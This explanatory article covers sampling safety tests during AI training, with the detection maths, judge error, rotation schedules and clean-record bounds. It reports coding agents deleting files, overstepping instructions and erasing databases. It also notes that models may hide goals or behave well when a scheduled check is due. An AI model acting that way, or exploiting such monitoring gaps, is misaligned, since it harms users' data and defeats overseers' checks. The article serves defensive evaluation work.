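# Running only a sample of safety tests during AI training, and the rare violations it can miss

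## How safety tests are used in training, and why only some are run

Safety testing during training means checking an AI model for forbidden behaviour while its developers are still changing it. A developer may have hundreds or thousands of tests, and running every one after every change could cost more than the training itself. Developers therefore usually run a sample, meaning some of the tests, on some of the model's outputs, at some moments. A sample can easily miss a failure that happens once in ten thousand outputs, or one that lasts a few minutes in a run of several weeks.

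### Training steps, rollouts and checkpoints

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and each change is called a training step. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a single update of the policy, the field's word for a model that chooses actions. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can test it, release it, or return to it if something goes wrong later.

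Models don't improve evenly from one checkpoint to the next. Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in stages. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, three successive intermediate checkpoints got 17.8%, 28.2% and 24.9% right, and the final model got 30.1%. How reliably a model follows a safety rule can also rise and fall between checkpoints, so a good result on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

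Much of the testing problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this loop for a chatbot. The chatbot generates a batch of answers to some prompts, a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences) ranks them, the weights shift towards the better answers, and the process repeats. An agent is a model that acts over many turns with tools such as a command line, and each of its outputs is a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single step of agent training, in which several rollouts start from the same state, a "reward worker" gives each finished rollout a number, the weights change accordingly, and the machines that produce rollouts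 receive the new weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the January version of the DeepSeek paper, lists 512 outputs per step for one of its models, with 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. Producing outputs takes most of the training time. Gao and colleagues measured its share at over 70% for agents, and *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% in one experiment, even though rollouts had four times as many processors as the weight updates. This matters for testing because most safety tests also require running the model.

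### One test and its judge

A constraint is a rule written as a condition that training must satisfy, such as the rule that a coding agent must never delete a file unless the user asked it to. An output that breaks a constraint is a violation. A safety test checks whether an output breaks one stated rule.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test tasks for coding agents, includes this test. It compares the files in the original project with the files that remain after the agent has finished, and flags the run if any file was removed without a request. The person or program that decides whether a run broke the rule is called the judge. For this test, the judge can be a few lines of code. For vaguer rules, such as changing nothing in the computer's set-up beyond what the task needs, Do and colleagues use another language model as the judge.

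The violation rate, written q, is the probability that one output is a violation under the test's conditions, and it can vary widely with those conditions. Do and colleagues found that the agent program smolagents, running the model GPT-5, made unrequested deletions in 24% of runs on file-management tasks and in none on code-writing tasks. One of the file-management tasks asks the agent to find and remove a stray file from a package, and agents often removed the wrong file without checking which files depended on which. Across ten combinations of agent program and model, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 24% for file management and never exceeded 0.5% for code writing. A developer who ran the deletion test only on code-writing tasks would have found almost no violations.

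The wording of the task can matter as much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent program Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, on two versions of 76 harmless tasks. The agent overstepped its instructions in 0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that passage.

### What it would cost to run everything

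A developer's test suite contains m tests, of which k run at a given step. The sampling fraction is s = k/m. Each test checks n outputs every time it runs.

Suppose a developer has m = 1,000 tests and runs each one on n = 20 outputs at each of 10,000 training steps. That makes 1,000 × 20 × 10,000 = 200 million outputs to judge. If the developer instead draws k = 50 tests at random at each step, so that s = 0.05, the total falls to 10 million.

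The full suite needs 20,000 outputs per step, about 39 times the 512 that the DeepSeek run used for training. Even the sampled version needs 1,000, roughly twice as many as the DeepSeek run used.

The example's dollar cost depends heavily on what kind of output the tests need. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent rollouts for about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. At that price, the full scheme would cost about $368 million and the sampled one about $18 million. Short chat answers cost far less, but the full scheme would still cost about twenty times as much as the sampled one. Ordinary agent benchmarks are expensive too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800, so repeating this after each of 10,000 steps would cost about $8 million. *EarlyEval* (2026)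 found that a single pass over one benchmark could cost more than $2,200.

Developers can save part of this by checking the rollouts that training has already produced. The deletion test then adds almost no cost, because it only compares two lists of files. Tests that use a language model as judge can cost more than the rollouts themselves. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), producing 24 rollouts cost $14.36, and judging them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on which of four judging systems was used. Existing rollouts also cover only the tasks used in training. If those are all code-writing tasks, the deletion test will find no violations, for the reason given above.

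### Sampling tests, outputs or steps

Drawing 50 tests out of 1,000 is only one way to cut the bill. The developer could also keep every test and check fewer outputs, or keep both and test at fewer steps. In the example, a cut by a factor of twenty costs the same whichever way it goes:

| What the developer samples | Tests per step (k) | Outputs per test (n) | Steps with testing | Outputs to judge |
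|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full testing) | 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 200 million |
| Tests | 50 | 20 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Steps | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 10 million |

The three ways to reduce testing leave different gaps. Running only a sample of the tests leaves 950 rules unchecked at any given step. Checking one output per test covers every rule at every step, but provides very little evidence about each. Testing at every twentieth step checks 500 checkpoints well but skips the 9,500 in between.

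Sampling by step is common in research. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the researchers saved a checkpoint every 2, 5 or 10 steps, more often where learning tended to be sudden. They then evaluated only the checkpoints where the reward had risen by at least 0.05 since the last one chosen, plus the one with the highest reward. This is a sensible way to follow behaviour that changes with the reward, but it would be a poor way to find a violation that comes and goes while the reward stays flat.

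Such a violation, which appears during training and disappears again before the end, is a transient violation. *SafeBranch* (2026), on training agents to act safely in simulated physical surroundings, contains a small example of safety moving the wrong way for a while: under one training method the safety score dipped at step 70 and then reached its best value at step 90. (The score came from 32 tasks and a single training run, so some of the dip may be noise.)

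What a model did at step 70 often doesn't matter if nobody will ever use that version. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gives the example of an intermediate checkpoint that used slurs. This is irrelevant if the released model doesn't use them, because anyone can test the released model for slurs. Earlier checkpoints matter more when the behaviour is hard to find in the final model. A model that learns to hide a bad goal may reveal it early, while it is still bad at hiding, and become much harder to catch with more training. The post puts the chance of that pattern, if such hidden goals arise at all, at somewhat over 50%, with great uncertainty.

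### What the developer does with the result

A safety test can serve as a training signal, an alarm, or evidence for a release decision, and a sampling rate can be adequate for one use but not another.

When a safety test is used as a training signal, its result goes into the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a case close to the deletion rule. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. It therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a language-model judge to score whole rollouts for training. Running a small fraction of the tests may be enough for training, provided that violations turn up often enough to learn from. A test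 skipped at one step comes up again later, and the model learns from the total over many steps.

A test used as an alarm has to catch a fault quickly, so that the developer can stop the run, find the cause and go back to a good checkpoint. With s = 0.05, each test runs once every 20 steps on average, which is often enough to catch a fault that persists for a thousand steps but not to reliably catch one that disappears after five.

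Evidence for release concerns the one checkpoint that users will get. Results from older checkpoints count for less because the weights have since changed, and a draw of 50 tests at the last step leaves the other 950 rules untested. Covering them all takes a full sweep, meaning every test in the suite on one version of the model, but the developer needs to do this only once. In the example, a full sweep takes 20,000 outputs. Even at 1,000 outputs per test, it takes a million, a tenth of what the sampled scheme uses over the whole run. That sweep would come far too late to warn of problems during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment.

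If a developer uses the same tests both to guide training and to judge the result, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interpreted Anthropic's account of testing its Claude 4 models to mean that the company runs the same evaluations on many snapshots and uses the results to steer training until most of them pass. Any checkpoint released this way will pass by construction. For GPT-5.3-Codex, however, OpenAI developed a new destructive-actions evaluation to measure whether the reward had worked.

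### Four ways for a violation to escape

Suppose a model has begun to delete files occasionally, and the developer's checks don't detect it. The simplest explanation is that the deletion test wasn't in the random sample. If the developer runs 50 of 1,000 tests at each training step, the deletion test is left out at 95% of steps.

A test can also miss a violation because the model happened to behave well on that run. Do and colleagues measured a violation rate of 12% on file-management tasks for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a single run has an 88% chance of showing no violation. Twenty runs would very probably show at least one, but if the rate were one in a thousand, they very probably would not.

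The judge may also have made a mistake. Do and colleagues compared language-model judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on a sample of 200 runs. Their best judge overall, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with the humans 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, but only 72% of the time on whether it had done what the task required. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with them only 48% of the time on excessive use of computing resources. Qu and colleagues used a judge made of fixed rules and checked it against human labels on 50 runs. It caught every violation that the humans found, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. A judge can also assess only what the recording contains. A log of typed commands misses the edits that an agent makes with its built-in file tools, so Qu and colleagues recorded both.

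Finally, there may be no test for the violation. An agent that empties a file but leaves it in place passes the deletion test, and the violation goes undetected unless the suite also tests for altered files, as the one by Do and colleagues does. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model trained for long tasks had failed during internal use in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures of this sort will always surface only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand.

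Running all m tests at every step prevents only the misses caused by not drawing a test. Misses caused by bad luck call for a larger n, and those caused by a faulty judge call for a better judge. If the needed test doesn't exist, someone has to think of it.

### Sample, or run everything?

Developers sample tests mainly to free money for other uses. In the example, sampling avoids judging 190 million outputs, and the savings could pay for more training. Sampling also lets the suite grow, because the cost depends on k and not on m. Fifty tests per step cost the same whether the developer draws them from 1,000 or from 5,000, although each test is run less often in the larger suite. With the same budget and 20 outputs per test, a developer who ran the whole suite at every step could include only 50 tests, and every other kind of failure would go untested. The pressure to sample is likely to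 grow, since reinforcement learning takes a rising share of computing budgets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this stage of DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 processor-hours, and that by 2026 single experiments could take 10,000 to 100,000.

However, a single failure can sometimes do irreversible damage. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and another, running in the code editor Cursor, that erased a company's production database and the backup stored beside it in 2026. A low average violation rate does not reduce the damage from such a failure. On this view, a developer who has a test for it and skips the test to save money has taken a risk on other people's behalf. Skipping the deletion test is particularly hard to justify, because comparing two lists of files takes little compute.

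Defenders of sampling can reply that full testing can also miss rare violations. Twenty runs per checkpoint will almost never show a deletion that happens once in 100,000 runs, and running all 1,000 tests at every checkpoint may leave a developer without the resources to run each test more times. The strength of this reply depends on how often the violation happens and how long it lasts.

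## The chance and the delay of catching a violation with sampled tests

The chance that sampled tests catch a violation depends on four numbers: how often it happens (q), how many training steps it lasts (T), what share of the suite the developer runs at each step (s), and how many outputs each test checks (n). The developer chooses s and n, but usually doesn't know q or T.

### The formulas and their assumptions

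Start with a single output. It breaks the rule with probability q, so it is clean with probability 1 − q. If a test checks n independent outputs, all of them are clean with probability (1 − q)^n, and the test finds at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. This only helps if the test runs, and a random draw picks it with probability s. The chance that one training step catches the violation is therefore

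d = s(1 − (1 − q)^n).

All T steps miss it with probability (1 − d)^T, so the chance of at least one detection in T steps is

1 − (1 − d)^T.

If the chance of detection at each step is d, the mean detection delay is 1/d steps, counting the step on which detection occurs. Similarly, the chance of rolling a six with a die is 1/6, so the first six takes six rolls on average.

The formula for d assumes that the n outputs are independent, that they share one violation rate, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the draw does not depend on how the model is behaving. The formula for T steps also assumes a fresh draw at every step and a constant violation rate. The mean delay is 1/d only if the violation also persists until a test finds it. If violations can stop earlier, some are never caught, so they have no delay to include in the mean.

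Engineers use the same arithmetic to find broken links in computer networks. *Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2013) studies links that fail without warning, so only a test message can reveal the fault. If the operator picks each test at random with fixed probabilities, the detection time follows a geometric distribution, which describes the wait for a first success in independent tries. The mean detection time is one divided by the chance that a single randomly chosen test finds the fault. The result also covers tests that catch a fault only some of the time, as a safety test does when q is small.

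A constant rate can fit real data well. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through chains of 20 coding requests. For every model, one fixed failure rate per request predicted the share of chains completed without a failure to within three percentage points, although the prediction was always slightly too high.

The assumption that outputs are independent fails more easily. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many outputs a model produces before its first unsafe one. This count follows a geometric distribution if the outputs are independent, but the paper lists several cases where they aren't: a chatbot may regenerate an answer in a way that depends on its earlier answers, an attacker may rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and a tool the model uses may behave differently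 over time. A developer can avoid some of this dependence by starting every output from the same clean state.

### One example in full

In the earlier example, the developer runs 50 of 1,000 tests at each step, on 20 outputs each (s = 0.05, n = 20). Suppose the model starts deleting files without permission in one output in a thousand (q = 0.001), and only the deletion test can catch this.

When the deletion test runs, all 20 outputs are clean with probability 0.999^20 = 0.9802, so the test finds a violation with probability 0.0198. It runs on one step in twenty, so the chance of detection per step is d = 0.05 × 0.0198 = 0.00099. The mean delay is 1/0.00099, or about 1,000 steps, which is a tenth of a 10,000-step run. The chance of detection within 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00099)^1,000, or about 63%.

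The deletion test checks 20 outputs once every 20 steps on average, which works out to one output per step. If one output in a thousand is a violation, the test should take about a thousand steps to find one.

Some such violations take much longer than the mean time to detect. Sampled tests catch half of them within about 700 steps, but one in twenty is still undetected after 3,000, so even a long run of clean checks doesn't rule out a violation this rare.

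If the developer runs all 1,000 tests at every step, s is 1 and d is 0.0198. The mean delay falls from about 1,010 steps to about 50.5, and detection within 1,000 steps is practically certain. Full testing also requires judging 20,000 outputs per step instead of 1,000, so both methods require about a million judged outputs, on average, to find a lasting violation. With sampling, the developer finds it about 960 steps later, and keeps updating a faulty model in the meantime.

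The same trade-off appears wherever an observer can't watch everything. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting changes in a data source, describes how sensors with limited power and bandwidth take longer to detect a change when they observe a smaller proportion of the data.

### Violations that disappear again

In the example, sampled testing takes about 1,000 steps on average to catch a violation, so it will probably miss a transient one that lasts 100. It catches such a violation with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00099)^100, or about 9%, compared with about 86% for full testing. Sampled testing can make up for judging fewer outputs per step by running longer, but only if the violation lasts long enough.

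The table gives the mean delay in catching a lasting violation and, in brackets, the chance of catching one that lasts 100 steps. Each test checks 20 outputs per run.

| Violation rate (q) | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.25 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 114 steps (59%) | 23 steps (99%) | 5 steps (over 99%) | 1 step (over 99%) |
| 1 in 100 | 549 steps (17%) | 110 steps (60%) | 22 steps (99%) | 5 steps (over 99%) |
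| 1 in 1,000 | 5,048 steps (2%) | 1,010 steps (9%) | 202 steps (39%) | 50 steps (86%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,048 steps (0.2%) | 10,010 steps (1%) | 2,002 steps (5%) | 500 steps (18%) |

Going from s = 0.05 to full testing always cuts the mean delay by a factor of twenty, but how much it raises the chance of catching a 100-step violation depends on the violation rate, q. If one output in ten is a violation, sampled testing almost always catches the 100-step violation, so full testing adds very little. If the rate is one in 10,000, even full testing misses four out of five such violations. Full testing raises the chance of detection most when the rate is around one in a thousand.

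Few violations start at their full rate, so the constant q in the table is a simplification. Suppose the rate of unrequested deletions climbs steadily from zero to 1% over 1,000 steps. The developer can calculate d separately for each step and multiply the chances of a miss. With s = 0.05 and n = 20, there is about a 70% chance of catching the problem by step 500, when the rate is 0.5%, and about a 99% chance by step 1,000. Sampled tests will usually catch a violation that keeps growing, but they may miss one that stays rare.

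### Many tests with few outputs, or few tests with many

The developer can use 1,000 outputs per step to run 50 tests with 20 outputs each, or all 1,000 tests with one output each. If the number of outputs is the only limit, spreading them over all the tests is never worse.

The reason is that each further output on the same test adds less than the one before. The first output catches the violation with probability q. The second only matters if the first was clean, so it adds q(1 − q), the third adds q(1 − q)², and so on. Moving the twentieth output of one test to a test that would otherwise not run can't lower the chance of a catch. For the same number of judged outputs, the developer can choose between running a share s of the tests on n outputs each and running all of them on sn outputs each, and

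s(1 − (1 − q)^n) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(sn).

The gain is tiny for rare violations because two of them rarely occur among the same 20 outputs, so few outputs are wasted. At q = 0.001, d rises from 0.00099 to 0.001, which shortens the mean delay by about ten steps out of a thousand.

The gain is large for frequent violations. At the 12% deletion rate that Do and colleagues measured for one coding agent, 50 tests with 20 outputs each give d = 0.046 and a mean delay of 22 steps, while 1,000 tests with one output each give d = 0.12 and a mean delay of 8 steps. If every output is a violation, the delays fall to 20 steps and one step, respectively. d can't exceed s, however blatant the violation is, because a test has to run to catch it.

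Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, proved a similar result about problem-solving. A model with a fixed total number of attempts solves the most problems if it tries each unsolved one once before retrying any. This holds however difficulty varies between problems, and even if the checker makes mistakes, as long as its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one. This is partly because a problem the model has already failed to solve is probably hard. They also drop each problem once the model has solved it. Once a test has found a confirmed violation, a developer could likewise stop running it until someone fixes the fault.

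When tests take a lot of compute to set up, it can be better to run fewer tests with more outputs each than to spread the outputs over more tests. An agent test may need a fresh virtual computer with a whole software project on it before the agent can produce any output. Suppose that setting up a test takes as much compute as producing ten outputs. Fifty tests with 20 outputs each then use 50 × (10 + 20) = 1,500 units of compute per step. The same compute is enough for only 136 tests with one output each. At q = 0.001, switching to those 136 tests reduces d from 0.00099 to 0.00014 and makes the delay seven times as long.

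For small q, the best number of outputs per test is roughly √(2c/q), where c is the set-up overhead of a test, measured in outputs. With c = 10 and q = 0.001, this gives ten tests of about 140 outputs each, and d rises to 0.0013. The approximation no longer holds at the deletion rate of 12%, where the exact calculation gives 75 tests of ten outputs each. The developer doesn't know q in advance, so any choice is a compromise. The ten-test plan would take about 99 steps to find the 12% violation, compared with 18 for the 75-test plan.

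### Random draws or a fixed rotation

A developer who runs 50 of 1,000 tests per step can work through them in a fixed order instead of choosing them at random, starting again at the end of the list. Every test then runs once every 20 steps.

When tests are drawn at random, some can go many steps without running. The probability that a given test is left out of a single draw is 0.95, so the probability that it is left out of 20 draws in a row is 0.95^20, or 36%. After 20 steps, about 360 of the 1,000 tests haven't run yet, and after 100 steps, about six still haven't.

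This is the coupon-collector problem, named after a shopper who needs a full set of coupons and finds a random one in each box of cereal. The last few coupons take the longest because most boxes contain ones the shopper already has. Berend and Sher (2026), in *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem*, analyzed the case where each box holds a fixed fraction of all the coupons, with no duplicates inside a box. This matches drawing 50 different tests at each step. Their formula gives an average of about 146 steps until all 1,000 tests have run at least once. They also show that the number still missing near that point roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, which gives about a 3.5% chance that some test hasn't run after 200 steps.

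Running every test once can still miss faults, because some are much harder to trigger than others. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) found that random software testing resembles collecting coupons of unequal rarity, with the probability of triggering each fault falling exponentially from one fault to the next.

The benefit of rotation depends on the violation rate. Cohen and colleagues compared random draws with rotation for tests run one at a time. With n equal tests, random draws take n steps on average to reach the one that can catch the violation. Rotation takes (n + 1)/2 on average and never more than n. In the example, a violation that appears in every output goes unnoticed for 20 steps on average with random draws and for 10.5 with rotation. Rotation also guarantees detection by step 20, whereas with random draws the violation has a 5% chance of staying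 undetected beyond step 58.

At q = 0.001, rotation has almost no advantage over random draws. The deletion test has to run about 50 times before it finds a violation, so it matters little whether those runs are evenly spaced. Rotation has a mean delay of about 1,000 steps and a 9.5% chance of catching a 100-step violation, compared with 1,010 steps and 9.4% for random draws. Rotation helps most when violations are frequent but brief. If the model deletes files in 12% of outputs for only 20 steps, rotation catches it 92% of the time and random draws catch it 61% of the time.

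Rotation has its own weakness because it runs each test at fixed intervals. *RFC 2330*, Paxson's 1998 framework for measuring internet traffic, describes two problems with measuring this way. If the thing being measured also follows a cycle, the measurements may always fall at the same point in it. Someone who knows the schedule can also behave well whenever a measurement is due. Paxson recommends random intervals, which avoid both problems.

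Training can have such cycles. For example, a developer might feed the model different kinds of task in a repeating order of 20 steps, and the model might delete files carelessly only during the five steps after a block of clean-up tasks. If the tests also rotate every 20 steps, the deletion test runs at the same point in every cycle, and there is a 75% chance that this point falls outside the five bad steps and the test always misses the problem. With random draws, a quarter of the deletion test's runs fall within the bad steps on average, and at a violation rate of 12% the mean delay before catching a violation is about 87 steps.

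A simple compromise is to reshuffle the list after each complete pass. Every test still runs once in each block of 20 steps, but at an unpredictable point. The longest possible gap between two runs of the same test grows from 20 steps to 39, and the average wait for the next run grows from 10.5 steps to about 12.

All of these schedules ignore the results of earlier tests. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) found that skipping observations by coin toss did significantly worse than a rule that used earlier observations. Such rules can also leave some cases untested. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), one such rule chose prompts from a set of attacks on safeguards. When the number of outputs equalled the number of prompts in the set, the rule had tried only 26% of the prompts.

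### When the judge makes mistakes

In the calculations so far, the judge recognises every violation and flags nothing else. If it instead recognises only a share a of real violations, the developer can replace q with aq in the formula for d. If the judge recognises 70% of violations, the mean delay in the main example rises from 1,010 steps to about 1,440.

This assumes that the judge misses violations at random. If it always misses deletions made through a certain tool, more runs will never reveal them.

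When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the judge is highly accurate. The sampled scheme judges 10 million outputs over the whole run. If one output in 100,000 is a violation, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags one clean output in 1,000, it will flag 100 violations and about 10,000 clean outputs. Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

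Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy, the base rate being how common the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed that a small network produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. With one false alarm per 1,000 entries, about 2% of alarms are real. With one per 100,000, the share would rise to only 66%, even if the software detected every intrusion. Axelsson expected that security officers facing so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

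A judge's record on common violations is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on rare ones. Qu and colleagues' rule-based judge was right about most of the runs it flagged, but the agents in their tests overstepped fairly often. If violations were much rarer, nearly all of the same judge's flags would be false alarms.

Testing more increases the number of false alarms people have to handle, but doesn't change the share of alarms that are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 clean outputs, the sampled scheme produces about one false alarm per step and full testing about 20. In the main example, where only the deletion test has any violations to catch, the developer would handle roughly a thousand false alarms from the whole suite before the first real one. This is a practical argument for sampling if people must investigate each alarm, although a developer could also spend the money on a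 better judge.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. CUSUM, a standard method in the statistical field of quickest change detection, adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm once the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detection. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) adapts this approach to an observer who has many data sources but can look at only one at a time, much like a developer with a large test suite.

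But counting flags works poorly for rare violations. If the violation rate and the false-alarm rate are both one in 1,000, the fault only doubles the number of flags on the deletion test, from one per 1,000 outputs to two. The evidence of a change would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 only after about 18,000 outputs on that test. Those odds are a reasonable standard when any of 1,000 tests could show a run of flags by chance. The sampled scheme checks one output per step on each test, so it would need about 18,000 steps, and the training run would end before then.

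Checking the flagged outputs again is far more efficient. In the case with 100 violations and 10,000 false alarms, suppose a second judge also recognises every violation and wrongly flags one clean output in 1,000. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, it will confirm all 100 violations and only about ten of the false alarms. About 91% of the remaining alarms are then real, and the second judge has checked only a thousandth of all outputs.

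Asking the same language model again is a weaker check. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) note in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* that its verdicts vary between runs, so people often ask several times and average the results. This reduces random errors, but a model that misunderstands a rule may misunderstand it every time.

### Violations that come in clusters

A violation rate of one in 1,000 can mean that every prompt carries the same small risk, or that most prompts are harmless and a few are very dangerous. *The Retry Tax* (2026) shows how much this difference matters for repeated attempts at tasks. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, two attempts at each complete 59% of them. If every task has a 50% chance, the average is the same, but two attempts complete 75%. A second attempt adds little in the mixed case because the easy tasks usually succeed the first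 time and the hard ones usually fail again.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 leads the model to delete files 10% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is still 0.001. If the deletion test draws 20 new prompts each time it runs, the chance of finding a violation per run is still 2%, and the mean delay is still about 1,010 steps. If it draws one prompt and produces 20 outputs from it, the chance falls to 0.9%, and the mean delay rises to about 2,280 steps.

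Using the same 20 prompts every time is even riskier. There is an 82% chance that none of them is dangerous, in which case the test will never find the violation. If the set contains one dangerous prompt, the mean delay is only about 200 steps. Fixed prompts make checkpoints easier to compare, but the developer should replace some of them regularly.

Real violation rates do vary this much. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to make several models respond to 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance of at least one success grew with the number of attempts, following 1 − (1 − q)^n. For most of the models, the average over all prompts grew far more slowly, because a small group of prompts had extremely low success rates. For example, if every prompt had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would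 leave 0.1% of prompts without a success, compared with 9% if the rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

Violations can also be limited to a very narrow set of inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of file formats that begin with a fixed code. If a test file lacks that code, the program rejects it before the behaviour being tested can occur. Similarly, a language model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase would have a violation rate of zero on any test whose prompts never contain the phrase.

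Clustering can be mild. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, several chains of requests came from the same software project and so shared its code and history. Accounting for this widened the margins of error by only one to three percentage points.

Violations can also cluster in time, which makes sampling less likely to catch them. At a constant violation rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the sampled scheme has a 63% chance of detection. If the same number of violations falls within 100 steps, at a rate of 1%, the chance is still 60%. If they all fall within a single step, where every output is a violation, the chance drops to 5%, because the deletion test has only one chance to be sampled. Full testing would always catch the violations in that step.

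Correlation between tests makes detection easier. An agent that has become careless with files may delete some, overwrite others and change settings that nobody asked it to touch. If one fault raises the violation rate to 0.001 on ten tests, any one of them can reveal it. Cohen and colleagues add up the chances from all the tests that can reveal a fault, which here gives a d of about 0.0099 and a mean delay of about 100 steps, compared with 1,010 for a single test. Developers who sample therefore have a reason to keep overlapping tests, even if those tests would be redundant in a full sweep.

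## What a record without violations proves

Suppose the deletion test has found no violations in 3,000 outputs. The model may never delete files without permission, but a model that does so once in 5,000 outputs would also pass all 3,000 checks more than half the time. A clean record therefore shows only that the violation rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. That limit depends on the number of checks, how independent they are, and what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

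### The rule of three

The chance that n independent checks all come out clean, (1 − q)^n, shrinks as the violation rate q rises. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the q that solves

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1%.

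Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. For shorter series, there is an exact formula, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies it to small medical trials. For 20 clean outputs, the formula gives a limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three.

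The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers records with violations in them. If a test finds k violations in n outputs, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would turn up only 5% of the time. One violation in 3,000 outputs raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. (Software often reports a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. The limit for a clean record is then about 3.7/n.)

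A stronger claim requires proportionally more checks. The last column uses the price given earlier, $1.84 per agent rollout.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean checks needed (95% confidence) | Cost for one test on one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $55,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $5.5 million |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. If 100 developers each had a model with a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, and each checked 3,000 outputs, about five would get a clean record by luck. A single clean record doesn't necessarily mean there is a 95% probability that the model's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible low rates were before the check.

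A developer who runs 1,000 tests has 1,000 chances to get a clean record by luck. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 limits hold together, the developer can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/1,000, which changes the limit from 3/n to about 9.9/n. If a full sweep produces 1,000 clean outputs per test, the developer can then be 95% confident that every violation rate is below about 1%. The limit for a single test would be 0.3%, so covering all 1,000 tests at once makes it only about three times looser.

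### What the developer believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics does give a probability that the violation rate is below a limit, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* violations in *a* + *b* checks. After *n* checks without a violation, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

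A uniform prior treats every violation rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, after n checks without a violation, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as the rule of three's limit of 3/n. Another standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a limit of about 1.9/n. Statisticians use both priors to represent ignorance, but after 3,000 clean checks the first gives a limit of 0.10% and the second 0.06%.

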